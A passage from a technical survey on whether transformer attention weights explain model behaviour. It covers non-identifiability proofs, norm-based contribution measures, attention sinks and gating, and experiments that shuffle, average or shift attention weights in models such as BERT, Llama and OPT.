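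Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that limiting the score matrix's rank to d_k doesn't make the scores unique before the softmax. Suppose d_k rows of the matrix are independent and every other row is a combination of them. One can add any null-space vectors to the independent rows, then rebuild the other rows with the same combinations. The new matrix has rank at most d_k and gives the same product with T. But transformers don't average their values with raw scores, so this result has limited bearing on attention weights.

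After the softmax, the argument no longer works. A set of weights determines its scores only up to a constant in each row:

score(i, t) = c_i + ln A(i, t)

Weights are reachable only if some choice of the constants c_i gives a score matrix of rank d_k or less. The null space no longer determines which weights are reachable, because the scores depend on the logarithm of the weights, so a small linear change in the weights is not a linear change in the scores. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore only postulate that reachable alternatives are hard to construct, and that they get harder to construct as d_k shrinks. As evidence, they built 1,000 random alternatives for each IMDb review in a set of reviews 66 to 128 tokens long. All the alternatives met Brunner and colleagues' conditions, but they all needed a score matrix of rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

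A random search will give this result even if reachable alternatives exist, because they would make up such a small part of all the alternatives that a random draw has no chance of hitting one.

Counting dimensions gives a better answer, although neither paper does it. Leaving aside constants added to whole rows, the score matrices of rank d_k form a set of dimension d_k(2n − 1 − d_k). Keeping the head's output the same at all n positions imposes n × d_v conditions. With 512 tokens and keys and values of length 64, the figures are:

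| | Number |
|---|---|
| Dimensions of the reachable weights | 61,376 |
| Conditions for the same output | 32,768 |
| Free directions left, at least | 28,608 |
| Free directions without the rank limit, at least | 228,864 |

For almost every setting of the scores, a continuous range of other reachable weights therefore gives exactly the same output. The count assumes that the 512 states are linearly independent, so that suitable query and key matrices can produce any queries and keys. Linear independence is possible because BERT's states have 768 dimensions.

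When keys and values have the same length, free directions appear when n exceeds d_v + 1. This is also Brunner and colleagues' threshold, so the objection does not overturn their conclusion. But Bhardwaj and colleagues are right that the limit removes most of the freedom and that shorter keys remove more. With 512 tokens and values of length 64, counting dimensions no longer guarantees that alternative weights exist if keys have 33 or fewer dimensions.

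As before, reaching one of these alternatives means changing parameters that the head also uses on every other text.

### A transformer with longer value vectors

Bhardwaj and colleagues also redesigned the encoder layer so that a head's output would determine its weights. In the standard design with 8 heads and 512-dimensional states, value vectors have length 512 / 8 = 64. The new layer uses value vectors of length 512 and adds the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. In theory, this makes the weights unique for texts of up to 512 tokens, but on IMDb the null space's dimension stayed at zero only up to about 380 tokens. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that this is because longer texts contain words with related meanings, whose vectors are more likely to be linear combinations of one another.

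Accuracy didn't suffer much. These are some of the results for one-layer models trained from scratch:

| Dataset | Standard, key length 1 | Modified, key length 1 | Standard, key length 64 | Modified, key length 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 88.4% | 88.8% | 80.3% | 87.7% |
| SST (three labels) | 64.3% | 59.9% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| SNLI | 67.5% | 68.3% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Yahoo Answers | 69.5% | 69.7% | 61.6% | 68.8% |

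The modified model's advantage at key length 64 may come from its extra parameters. The standard model's results are more informative, because it did better with keys of length 1 than with keys of length 64 on all ten datasets. A head with one-number keys can do little more than rank the tokens in a single order or its reverse. If that is enough for these tasks, they require little from attention, and the results are weak evidence of how much the change would reduce a large language model's performance.

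The redesign's longer value vectors make each head's weights recoverable from that head's output but not, in general, from the layer's output. The layer adds eight outputs of 512 numbers each, and the heads' separate contributions can't be identified from the sum alone. At each position the layer passes on 512 numbers, while its eight heads have 8(n − 1) weights to determine. Those weights can be uniquely determined only if n is at most 65, the same limit as in the standard design.

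Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, argues that summing the heads' outputs makes them unrecoverable in ordinary transformers too, and counts 360,448 undetermined numbers per layer for a 512-token text in BERT. But someone who knows the output matrix can recover them if that matrix is invertible. BERT's 12 heads produce 12 × 64 = 768 numbers per token and the output matrix is 768 × 768, so applying its inverse to the sum gives back every head's output. The count may be relevant to later layers, which have no such inverse built in.

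### One query, with the same vectors as keys and values

The LSTM classifier with dot-product attention is a simpler case because it scores and averages the same vectors, and its reachable weights are unique. The following derivation applies a standard fact about exponential families, which are sets of probability distributions of the form exp(q · h_t) divided by a normalising sum. Shim (2022), in *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Transformers*, points out that dot-product attention weights have this form, with the query as the parameter.

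Hold the states h_1 to h_n fixed and let the query q vary, with the scaling factor absorbed into q. Define

F(q) = ln Σ_t exp(q · h_t)

Its first derivative (the gradient) is the context vector, and its matrix of second derivatives is the covariance of the states under the attention weights:

∇F(q) = Σ_t α_t h_t = c

∇²F(q) = Σ_t α_t h_t h_tᵀ − c cᵀ

Shim gives the first of these identities for attention. *Don't Read Everything* (2026), which covers a more efficient form of attention, gives both. A covariance matrix is positive semidefinite, so F is convex.

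Suppose two queries q and q′ give the same context vector c, and let u = q′ − q. As the query moves in a straight line from q to q′, u · c changes at a rate equal to the variance of u · h_t under the current weights. A variance can't be negative, so u · c never falls. But u · c has the same value at both ends, so the variance must be zero throughout. Since every weight is positive, u · h_t must then be the same for every token. Replacing q with q′ therefore adds the same constant to every score. This doesn't change the softmax output, so the weights are identical.

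Two different reachable distributions never give the same context vector. Textbooks usually state uniqueness for the parameter, which here is the query, rather than for the distribution. *Exponential Families and Graphical Models* (Zhu, 2011) states that each average comes from only one parameter exactly when the family is minimal, and *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) also says that the map from parameters to averages is one-to-one for minimal families. Here, minimal means that no non-zero vector u gives u · h_t the same value for every token. Without that condition, several queries can give the same context vector, but they also give the same weights.

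Zhu adds that, for a minimal family, every average strictly inside the region spanned by the vectors comes from some parameter. Zhu also notes that the exponential-family distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions with that average, meaning that it is the most even. Any hand-set weights that reproduce the context vector exactly must therefore be more concentrated than the model's own.

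For example, let the three states in "superb acting, slow" be the single numbers 3, 1 and −1. Weights set by hand can give an average of 1.6 with any weight on "superb" from 0.3 to 0.65, but weights computed from a query give that average only when they are about 0.495, 0.310 and 0.195.

### Different context vectors with the same prediction

The prediction doesn't uniquely determine the weights, because the output layer uses only θ · c. Suppose the states are (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), and the output layer uses only the first coordinate, so the contributions are still 3, 1 and −1.

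| Query | Weights | Context vector | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.23, −0.05) | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | (1.6, 0.3) | 1.6 |
| (0.35, 0.92) | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | (1.6, 0.5) | 1.6 |

The second query moves the highest weight from "superb" to "acting" without changing the states or the prediction. The query is a learned parameter in this classifier, so the classifier can produce either set of weights.

For a long text, the reachable weights have as many dimensions as the query, and keeping a two-label prediction unchanged removes one of them. If the states had 128 dimensions, the reachable weights for a 179-token review could typically vary in 127 independent directions without changing the prediction, compared with 177 for weights set by hand. Restricting Jain and Wallace's search to reachable weights would therefore narrow it without ruling out alternatives.

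### Separate keys and values

A transformer head scores keys k_t and averages values v_t. Its output now responds to the query through the covariance between the two:

∂(Σ_t α_t v_t)/∂q = Σ_t α_t v_t k_tᵀ − (Σ_t α_t v_t)(Σ_t α_t k_t)ᵀ

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so the output can rise and then fall back to an earlier value as the query moves in one direction.

Three tokens are enough to show this. Let their states be (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), with the first number as the key and the second as the value. A query of 0.69 gives weights of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and a query of −0.69 gives the same weights in reverse order. The output is 5/7 both times. Here the alternative weights can be reached without changing the keys.

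The guarantee still holds if the keys are a linear function of the values, since equal averages of the values then imply equal averages of the keys. BERT need not meet this condition, because its key and value matrices each reduce a 768-dimensional state to 64 numbers, and training can make them keep different information. The derivation also doesn't cover additive attention, which passes the states through a tanh before scoring them. Shim acknowledges that leaving out the learned matrices is a serious limitation of the exponential-family account.

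Even so, a single query has little freedom if the keys are fixed. The query and the head's output each have 64 numbers, so queries that produce the same output should be isolated points, as in the example. The continuous range of alternatives in the earlier count depends on changing the keys as well.

### One text or every possible input

All these results concern one text at a time. Requiring a change in the scoring function to leave the output unchanged on every input is much more restrictive. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, studies networks built only from single-head attention layers, with no residual connections or feed-forward networks. For all but exceptional parameter settings, the input–output function of such a network determines the scores in every layer, and therefore the attention weights on every input.

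The proof uses inputs in which all the token vectors are nearly the same. If they differ by a small amount ε, the first layer changes their average at order ε² and shrinks the differences between them to order ε³. The second layer therefore changes the average at order ε⁶, and the third at order ε¹⁸. Because each layer's effect on the average begins at a different order, one can work out the first layer's scores, subtract its effect, and do the same for the next layer.

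One exception occurs when a layer makes all the token vectors identical. Later layers then average copies of one vector, so their attention scores could be anything without changing the result.

*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves a similar result for several heads in a single layer. Heads with different score matrices can't match or cancel one another across all inputs. If two heads have the same score matrix, the function determines only their combined values, but their attention weights are identical anyway.

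These theorems are consistent with the success of Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries. The adversaries use a different kind of network, and they match the base model only approximately, on a finite set of texts. Konda's theorem requires exact agreement over a continuous range of input vectors, most of which don't correspond to words. Approximate agreement can be almost useless for recovering the scores. In one of Konda's simulations, the only unknown was a single number that sets the last layer's scores. Noise of about 10⁻¹⁰ in the output gave an error of 0.5% in that number, and noise of about 10⁻⁷ gave an error of 131%.

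## High attention weights on vectors that contribute little

Each position adds a vector multiplied by an attention weight to a head's output, so the size of its contribution depends on both. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4, five times as long. A heatmap of the weights would still show the first position as four times as important. Such mismatches are common in trained transformers and follow a pattern, because training adjusts the weights and the vectors to each other.

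### The length of the weighted vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the whole product. A head's value and output matrices turn each state x_j into a transformed vector

f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V) W_O

where b_V is a learned constant. The head's output at position i is Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), and the length ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖ measures what position j adds to it. Serrano and Smith had also corrected the weight with a second factor, a gradient, but theirs depends on the predicted label. The norm describes only the head's own output.

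Across 992 Wikipedia passages, BERT's raw attention weights were very high on the classification token, the separator, full stops and commas, but these tokens contributed little when measured by norm. The rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for classification tokens, −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Clark and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that BERT attends to the separator when there is nothing useful for a head to collect. The separator's short vectors could make this possible, because a head can give them high weight and still add little to its output.

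Within an average head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths was 22% of their mean, so the correction is modest for most ordinary words. But the lengths depended strongly on how common a word is. Frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length and only 0.06 with attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words by shortening their vectors, which a heatmap of weights can't show. Something similar may explain why Dangal and Shakya saw little benefit from adding attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation in later language models.

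Kobayashi and colleagues also tested translation. They paired each English word with the German word that had the largest weight or the largest norm, and compared the pairs with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms. Two standard alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. For these weight and norm results, they used the decoder's latest input word. Using the word it outputs next raised the error rates to 47.7% and 41.4%, so the choice of word mattered more than replacing weights with norms.

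A norm ignores direction. If two positions add vectors of length 0.4 that point in opposite directions, both have large norms but together they add nothing. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include direction by projecting each weighted vector onto the output o_i:

c_ij = α_ij × (‖f(x_j)‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, f(x_j))

For one head, these contributions sum to 1, and a negative contribution means that the token's weighted vector points away from the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the first token, the attention weight alone explained 45% of the variance in contributions, weight times length explained 58%, and weight times cosine explained 83%. So the main claim from 2020, that weights alone are a poor measure, also holds in this much larger and newer model, but length matters less than cosine.

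These measures cover only the attention layer. In a follow-up, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), Kobayashi and colleagues included the residual connection and the normalisation step. They found that mixing information between tokens through attention affected the states less than people had assumed.

### Attention sinks

In today's language models, the largest mismatch between a token's attention weight and its vector's contribution is usually at the first token. This token is typically an attention sink, meaning a token that receives a lot of attention but has little to do with the text's meaning. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the first token often has the highest weight in 98% of the heads in LLaMA and other widely used models.

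Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured the share of heads whose average attention weight on the first token was above 0.3. On ordinary text, the share was 77% in GPT2-XL, 92% in LLaMA2-7B and 99% in LLaMA3-8B. It was still 91% in LLaMA3-8B on random strings of tokens, so the sink doesn't depend on meaning. When the text was a single repeated token, the share fell to zero in both LLaMA models but was still 62% in GPT2-XL. With repeated tokens, every position in the LLaMA models averages copies of the same vector and ends up with the same state, so no position stands out as a sink. GPT2-XL adds a different position vector to each token, which keeps the states different.

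Sinks have short value vectors. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compared the sink's value vector with a typical one in the same head and found median ratios between 0.05 and 0.30 across models. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured the first token's average share in two ways:

| Model | Share of attention | Share of contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.632 | 0.243 |
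| Llama 8B | 0.708 | 0.142 |

The reported figures for the 3B model are the same as those for the 8B, which may be a copying error. Even so, the first token's weight overstates its contribution by a factor of about 2.6 in the smaller model and 5 in the larger one.

The sink's vectors also depend little on the word in the first position. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced this in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers add enormous values to a few dimensions of the first token's state. The normalisation before each attention layer then shrinks everything else, which leaves almost the same vector whatever the word was. At least 98% of the vocabulary produced these extreme values when placed first. The first state in a decoder-only model contains no information about other words, and by the middle layers the part that attention uses retains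 little about its own word either.

### Why the weights have to go somewhere

Softmax forces each head to hand out a total weight of exactly 1, even when it has nothing useful to add. A token with a short value vector is a cheap place to put the excess. Suppose the sink's value vector is zero and its weight is α_0. The head's output is then

Σ_{j≥1} α_j v_j = (1 − α_0) × Σ_{j≥1} p_j v_j

where p_j = α_j / (1 − α_0) are the other weights rescaled to sum to 1. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) uses this identity to describe the sink as an implicit gate. If α_0 is 0.7, the head adds 30% of what it would otherwise add, and if α_0 rises to 0.9, it adds only 10%. A sink's weight can thus have a large effect on the output even though its vector contributes nothing.

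Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, trained a one-layer transformer on an artificial task to see how sinks develop. After most characters, the next one was drawn from a fixed table of probabilities, but after any of three trigger characters, it was a copy of the character before the trigger. The feed-forward network learned the table and the attention head learned to copy. On ordinary characters, where the model didn't need the head, the head put most of its weight on the start token, which had the shortest value vector. Disabling the head ruined the copying but didn't affect the other predictions.

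Both kinds of error were close to zero after about 1,000 training steps, but the start token's score kept rising and its value vector kept shrinking. The two changes reinforce each other. Spare weight does the least harm on a token with a short value vector, so training raises the start token's score. The larger weight then makes anything left in the vector interfere with many predictions, so training shrinks the vector further. In a simplified version of the model with the value vector held constant, the start token's score a grows at a rate proportional to e^(−2a). After training time t, a ≈ ½ ln t, so the weight left for all other tokens falls roughly as 1/√t.

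The same analysis shows how closely a weight and its vector depend on each other. Give the n other tokens scores of zero and let S be the sum of their value vectors. The head's output is

(e^a β + S) / (e^a + n)

where β is the start token's value vector. This is zero whenever β = −S / e^a. Very different scores can therefore silence the head equally well, provided that the vector changes to match. With a weight of 0.5 on the start token, its vector must be the exact opposite of the others' average. With a weight of 0.8, a quarter of that length is enough. In theory a small weight would do, but real texts differ in S, and no single β can cancel them all. A large weight on a short vector keeps the output small for any text, which is probably why training ends up there. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that on trigger tasks of this general kind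 a softmax transformer has to form a sink.

Full-sized models behave similarly in most respects. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text. During OLMo-7B's training, the start token's value vector shrank steadily, but the evidence on whether the token's score grew logarithmically was inconclusive.

Gu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether attention weights depend on value vectors. They trained small LLaMA-style models, with about 60 million parameters excluding embeddings, and gave each head an extra slot with a learned key and a fixed value vector. The models below differed only in the length of that fixed vector.

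| Length of the fixed value vector | Heads with a sink at the extra slot | Heads with a sink at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% |

When the extra slot held a zero vector, it became the attention sink, but when it held a long vector, it received little attention and the first token became the sink again. The models' validation losses differed by no more than 0.01. Attention maps from the zero-vector and long-vector models would look quite different for reasons unrelated to the text.

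### Removing the sum-to-one rule or adding a gate

If sinks arise because attention weights must sum to 1, relaxing that requirement should remove them. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid that scores each token separately, so a head can give every token a low weight. In the small models, the share of heads with a sink fell from 18.2% to 0.4%. When they made the sigmoid weights sum to 1, the share rose to 30.2%, so the function matters less than the normalisation. At 1 billion parameters, the unnormalised sigmoid lowered the share from 45.1% to 2.5%, while validation loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. To compare the designs, they had to rescale the sigmoid weights to sum to 1 before measuring them.

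Another option is to keep softmax and add a gate, a learned factor that multiplies the head's output and can bring it close to zero. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu and others, 2025) introduced this method. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a separate gate for each head reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, while a gate shared across heads reduced it only to 30.1%.

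Sun and colleagues ran a broader comparison, training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Gate | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| One per channel, computed from the current state | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| One per head, computed from the current state | 6.4% | 10.1 |
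| One for all heads, computed from the current state | 31.2% | 10.2 |
| One per head, the same for every input | 41.3% | 10.1 |
| Computed from position only | 41.1% | 10.1 |

Sinks nearly disappear only when each head can adjust its own output to the current input. We would expect this from the identity with (1 − α_0), since a sink also lets each head make that adjustment. The gated models predict text as well as the ungated one, so a model doesn't need sinks to perform well if it has another way to reduce a head's output.

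Gating may also act on the value vectors directly. During training, the first token's value vector receives a gradient from each of the many later positions that attend to it. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) points out that a gate reduces all of these gradients even if the attention weights stay fixed.

Other design choices affect sinks. Sun and colleagues found that only 4.1% of heads had a sink when each head worked with 8 dimensions, compared with 46.0% at 128. They argue that a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from the other keys. When they trained only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of preceding text, the share of heads with a sink fell to 13.0% with no change in perplexity. They infer that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words by absorbing the weight that distant words would otherwise get.

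The newest models may still have sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* notes that Qiu's evidence covers contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and a model with 15 billion parameters, and that neither the length nor the architecture matches what companies now deploy.

### Three accounts of what a sink does

The oldest explanation for attention sinks is that they let a head do nothing. If so, sinks should appear when a head isn't needed and disappear when the head has another way to switch off. The artificial task, the Llama head that goes dormant on Wikipedia text and the gating results all support this explanation.

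A second account treats the sink as a bias, a learned constant inside the attention layer. It predicts that the sink's key and value hardly change from text to text, and that a learned key with a zero value can replace the sink. Both predictions hold. But even when the sink's key is constant, its attention weight depends on the query, so the amount of damping varies with the input. This explains why a gate that was the same for every input left most of the sinks in place.

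On the third account, the sink's vector is itself useful, so removing it should harm predictions. As Cunningham and Muça Cirone scaled the first token's value vector down to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose steadily. They also found that this vector points somewhat against the other value vectors, with a cosine of about −0.2, while those vectors have cosines of about 0.2 with one another. They conclude that a sink actively suppresses information by cancelling the drift that builds up from many small weights.

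Their measurements are good evidence against the idea that the sink's vector is effectively zero, but weaker evidence against the idea that its purpose is to keep the head's output small. In the formula β = −S / e^a, the vector that cancels a head's output points against the sum of the others, so the first account should also predict opposition. Suppose the other vectors have length 1 and the sink's has length 0.2, with the cosines just given, and the head spreads its remaining weight evenly over many tokens. The output has length 0.45 with no weight on the sink, 0.14 with a weight of 0.75 and 0.20 with all the weight on it, so it is smallest when the sink partly cancels the rest. Setting the sink's vector to zero at a weight of 0.75 would raise the output along the other tokens' shared direction from about 0.04 to 0.11, and later layers would receive a signal that was absent in training.

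The harm from removing the vector also complicates the usual way of ranking these measures. Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested them by setting the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero, on the principle that a better ranking does more damage. Contributions did best, then norms, then raw weights, but they had excluded the sinks from removal. Without that exclusion, ranking by raw weight removed the sinks first and the models collapsed immediately. By the test's standard, the raw weights had identified the most important tokens. Excluding sinks makes sense if the goal is to find words that carry meaning, but the test then no longer measures what the model depends on.

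Some sinks may do more than dampen a head. *BOS Summary* (2026) mentions recent work arguing that sinks in models that handle images and text encode global information that shapes the output. The first token can't encode information about the prompt that follows it, but a sink further along can encode much of it. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes sinks with short value vectors from those with long ones, which can dominate a head's output at many positions. Deleting the sink's column from a heatmap would hide these cases, and the weights don't show which kind of sink a head has.

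## Replacing, shifting or freezing attention weights in transformers

Most experiments that set attention weights by hand used small recurrent classifiers with one attention layer. Transformers are harder to test because changing the weights in one layer also affects the states and weights in later layers. Researchers have shuffled transformers' attention weights, replaced them with averages and shifted them towards chosen words. The effects range from almost nothing to a large loss of accuracy.

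### When the weights are a text's only route to the output

Vashishth and colleagues found that shuffling attention weights does little harm to recurrent models that read one text but a lot to those that read two. They also set the attention weights equal, either throughout training or only afterwards, and comparing these two cases helps explain why the models respond differently to shuffling. Losses are in percentage points of accuracy, or BLEU points for translation.

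| Task | Score with learned weights | Loss, equal weights throughout training | Loss, equal weights only after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 90.7% | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| SNLI | 75.7% | 41.8 | 42.9 |
| CNN | 63.4% | 30.8 | 55.9 |
| bAbI, one relevant fact | 96.1% | 44.4 | 63.4 |
| English–German translation | 31.3 BLEU | 10.4 | 29.4 |

They argue that attention over a single text is only a gate. If so, an encoder trained with equal attention weights could learn to do the same gating by making the states of unimportant words small, which would explain why the score on IMDb drops by only 0.8 points.

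The SNLI result has a simpler explanation. The model has to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. As Vashishth and colleagues describe the design, the query comes from the hypothesis, but the classifier receives only a weighted sum of the premise's states, so the hypothesis can affect the answer only by changing the weights. When the weights are equal, the hypothesis has no effect, and accuracy is 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give. The model therefore needs the weights, but this doesn't show that the largest ones fall on the words that justify the answer.

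In translation, equal attention weights still give the decoder an average of the source sentence's representations. A model trained with equal weights reached 20.9 BLEU, but a model trained with ordinary attention fell to 1.9 BLEU when its weights were replaced with equal ones.

Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled the weights of BERT and of a translation transformer, one layer after another. Performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including classification of a single text. They argue that self-attention isn't a gate, because each position scores the other tokens against its own query. In the translation model, performance fell most when they shuffled the decoder's first step and the weights connecting the decoder to the encoder, which nearly cut the decoder off from the source sentence.

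The damage probably has two other causes. It compounds when several layers are shuffled, and shuffling moves large weights from tokens with short value vectors, such as the separator, to tokens with longer ones, so a head that added almost nothing can then add a lot.

Even if shuffling the attention weights affects a transformer's output, the weights may not accurately reflect what the model relies on. Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2020 that a transformer can keep its accuracy while its attention weights are misleading in this way.

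### Giving every text the same weights

A less destructive test keeps each head's usual pattern but stops it from adapting to the text. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, did this with the base and large versions of three pretrained encoders, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. For each head, they averaged the attention matrices A_i from the N texts in a task's training set:

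C = (1/N) Σ_i A_i

They then used C for every text. Information still passed between words, but always in the same proportions between the same positions. They kept the encoder's parameters frozen and trained a small classifier for each task on the states of all the layers.

Many heads put a lot of weight on the separator token, whose position normally depends on the length of the text. Hassid and colleagues always placed this token at the end of the input, with another in the middle when there were two sentences, so that an average matrix could keep the weight on separators.

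Scores fell by 8% on average. The table gives the results for RoBERTa-base. In the "no attention" column, all the weights are zero, so no information passes between words inside the encoder. The last column gives the share of the score lost by removing attention that the average weights recover.

| Task | Original weights | Average weights | No attention | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
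| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| MultiNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |

Hassid and colleagues conclude that pretrained transformers depend less on input-specific attention than people had thought. The results in the last two columns are more mixed. The classifier does fairly well on several tasks without any attention, so a small drop from the original score can mean losing much of what attention had added. The average weights recover only about a quarter of that contribution on MultiNLI, but nearly all of it on the tasks that label individual words, probably because the neighbouring words are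 usually enough to determine the label.

The average matrices fit this explanation. In about 90% of them, tokens attended mostly to themselves or their neighbours, and about 40% put most of their weight on special tokens. Matrices averaged over MultiNLI texts worked about as well on the other tasks as matrices made from those tasks' own texts, so the patterns are fairly general.

Some heads can lose their input-specific weights without much harm. To find them, Hassid and colleagues gave each head a mixture of the two matrices,

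B = λA + (1 − λ)C

and trained λ along with the classifier. They then replaced the heads with the smallest λ. In almost all cases, replacing half the heads caused no major drop, and a few models improved slightly. A heatmap from one of these heads may look informative, but much of it would probably look the same for any other text.

Models with higher original scores lost more performance when all their heads had constant weights. The comparison includes only six models from three families, but if the trend continues, stronger models will depend on input-specific weights more than results for BERT indicate.

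Performance in all three families fell more on predicting hidden words, the task they were pretrained on. For the base models, log perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5, so perplexity was roughly 2.7 to 4.5 times as high if the logarithms are natural. Hassid and colleagues suggest that the models are too specialised in this task to adapt. They cite ELECTRA, an encoder with a different training task, whose log perplexity rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA started from a much worse value, 3.51 compared with about 2, so it may have had less room to get worse.

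Using constant attention weights in every layer also changes the states, and the classifier learns from the changed states. A high score therefore shows that these states still contain the information needed for the task, but not that the original model would have given the same answers with different weights.

### Pushing attention towards function words

In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya tested whether language models predict better when they attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation. Earlier research had suggested that these function words help models retain information from the preceding text. Dangal and Shakya added a bonus δ to the score of every function word, in every layer and head, before the softmax:

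weight ∝ exp(score + δ)

With δ = 2, the mean weight on function words five tokens back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The paper reports these as increases of 16% and 24% relative to the original weights.

The increases are surprisingly small. A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a function word against any other word by e², or about 7.4. In a single row of weights, this would produce an increase of 16% to 24% only if function words already had about 80% of the total. Averaging over heads and changes in the scores of later layers may each explain part of the discrepancy. Dangal and Shakya checked the shift only at a distance of five tokens, although they report results at distances up to 90 tokens.

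The bonus had no significant benefit in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. In OPT-1.3B, it improved results by 1.6 percentage points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and worsened them by 0.3 points at 40 to 90. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, it worsened results by up to 5 points, but that figure comes from two runs with the smallest bonus, δ = 0.1, so it may be noise.

It is unclear what these percentage points measure. The paper defines "degradation" as the fall in attention with distance and describes no separate outcome for this experiment. If degradation was the outcome, the experiment shows how one change to the weights affected another attention statistic, but not how it affected predictions.

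In a separate test, the models read four facts about people with invented names and had to rank the right name above the other three. The table compares success on this test with how much attention fell at a distance of 80 tokens relative to 5 tokens.

| Model | Loss of attention | Right name ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

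Of LLaMA and OPT, the model that lost less attention did better. This is what one would expect from the loss of attention, although Dangal and Shakya say it is the opposite. With so few models, this doesn't show that attention made the difference. The results within each model are better evidence for their view. OPT's success rose from 36% at 10 tokens to 84% at 80, although its attention fell over the same range. But the competing facts were also farther apart at the longer distances, which may have made them easier to distinguish.

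They conclude that function words help through the information in their states, not through the attention they receive. They also tried inserting commas at likely clause boundaries. At 80 tokens in GPT-2, the commas lowered the probability of the correct word by 0.007, while random content words lowered it by 0.029. They reason that a comma adds a new state, whereas the attention bonus only redirects attention to states that are already fixed. But the bonus applied in every layer, so it also changed the states from the second layer onwards.

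### Letting later layers respond

After changing the attention weights in one layer, a researcher can either let later layers compute new weights from the altered states or make them reuse the weights from the original run. These two choices can give very different results.

Suppose the second layer of a small transformer reads two positions, A and B. Each state is a single number that serves as both key and value, and the query is 1. The first layer outputs a state of 3 at A and 2 at B. Now suppose different weights in the first layer reduce A's state to 0.

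| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.73 | 0.27 | 2.73 |
| After it, old weights in the second layer | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| After it, new weights in the second layer | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.76 |

When the second layer can respond, it moves most of its weight to B and makes up for more than half of the damage.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues seem to have seen this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025). To stop the model from copying a name, they had to interfere with roughly 3% to 10% of its heads. When they froze the attention weights of all the other heads, interfering with fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, a head in a later layer starts attending to it. They call this the "hydra head" effect and leave a detailed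 study for later.

Backup components are easy to miss because removing one from an intact model may barely change the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes finding them by measuring how much the output changes when one removes a component from the intact model, then repeating the measurement with a chosen set of other components already removed. Removing a backup should change the output more in the second measurement. In the example, setting B's state to 0 changes the output by 0.13 if A is intact, but by 1.76 if A's state is already 0.

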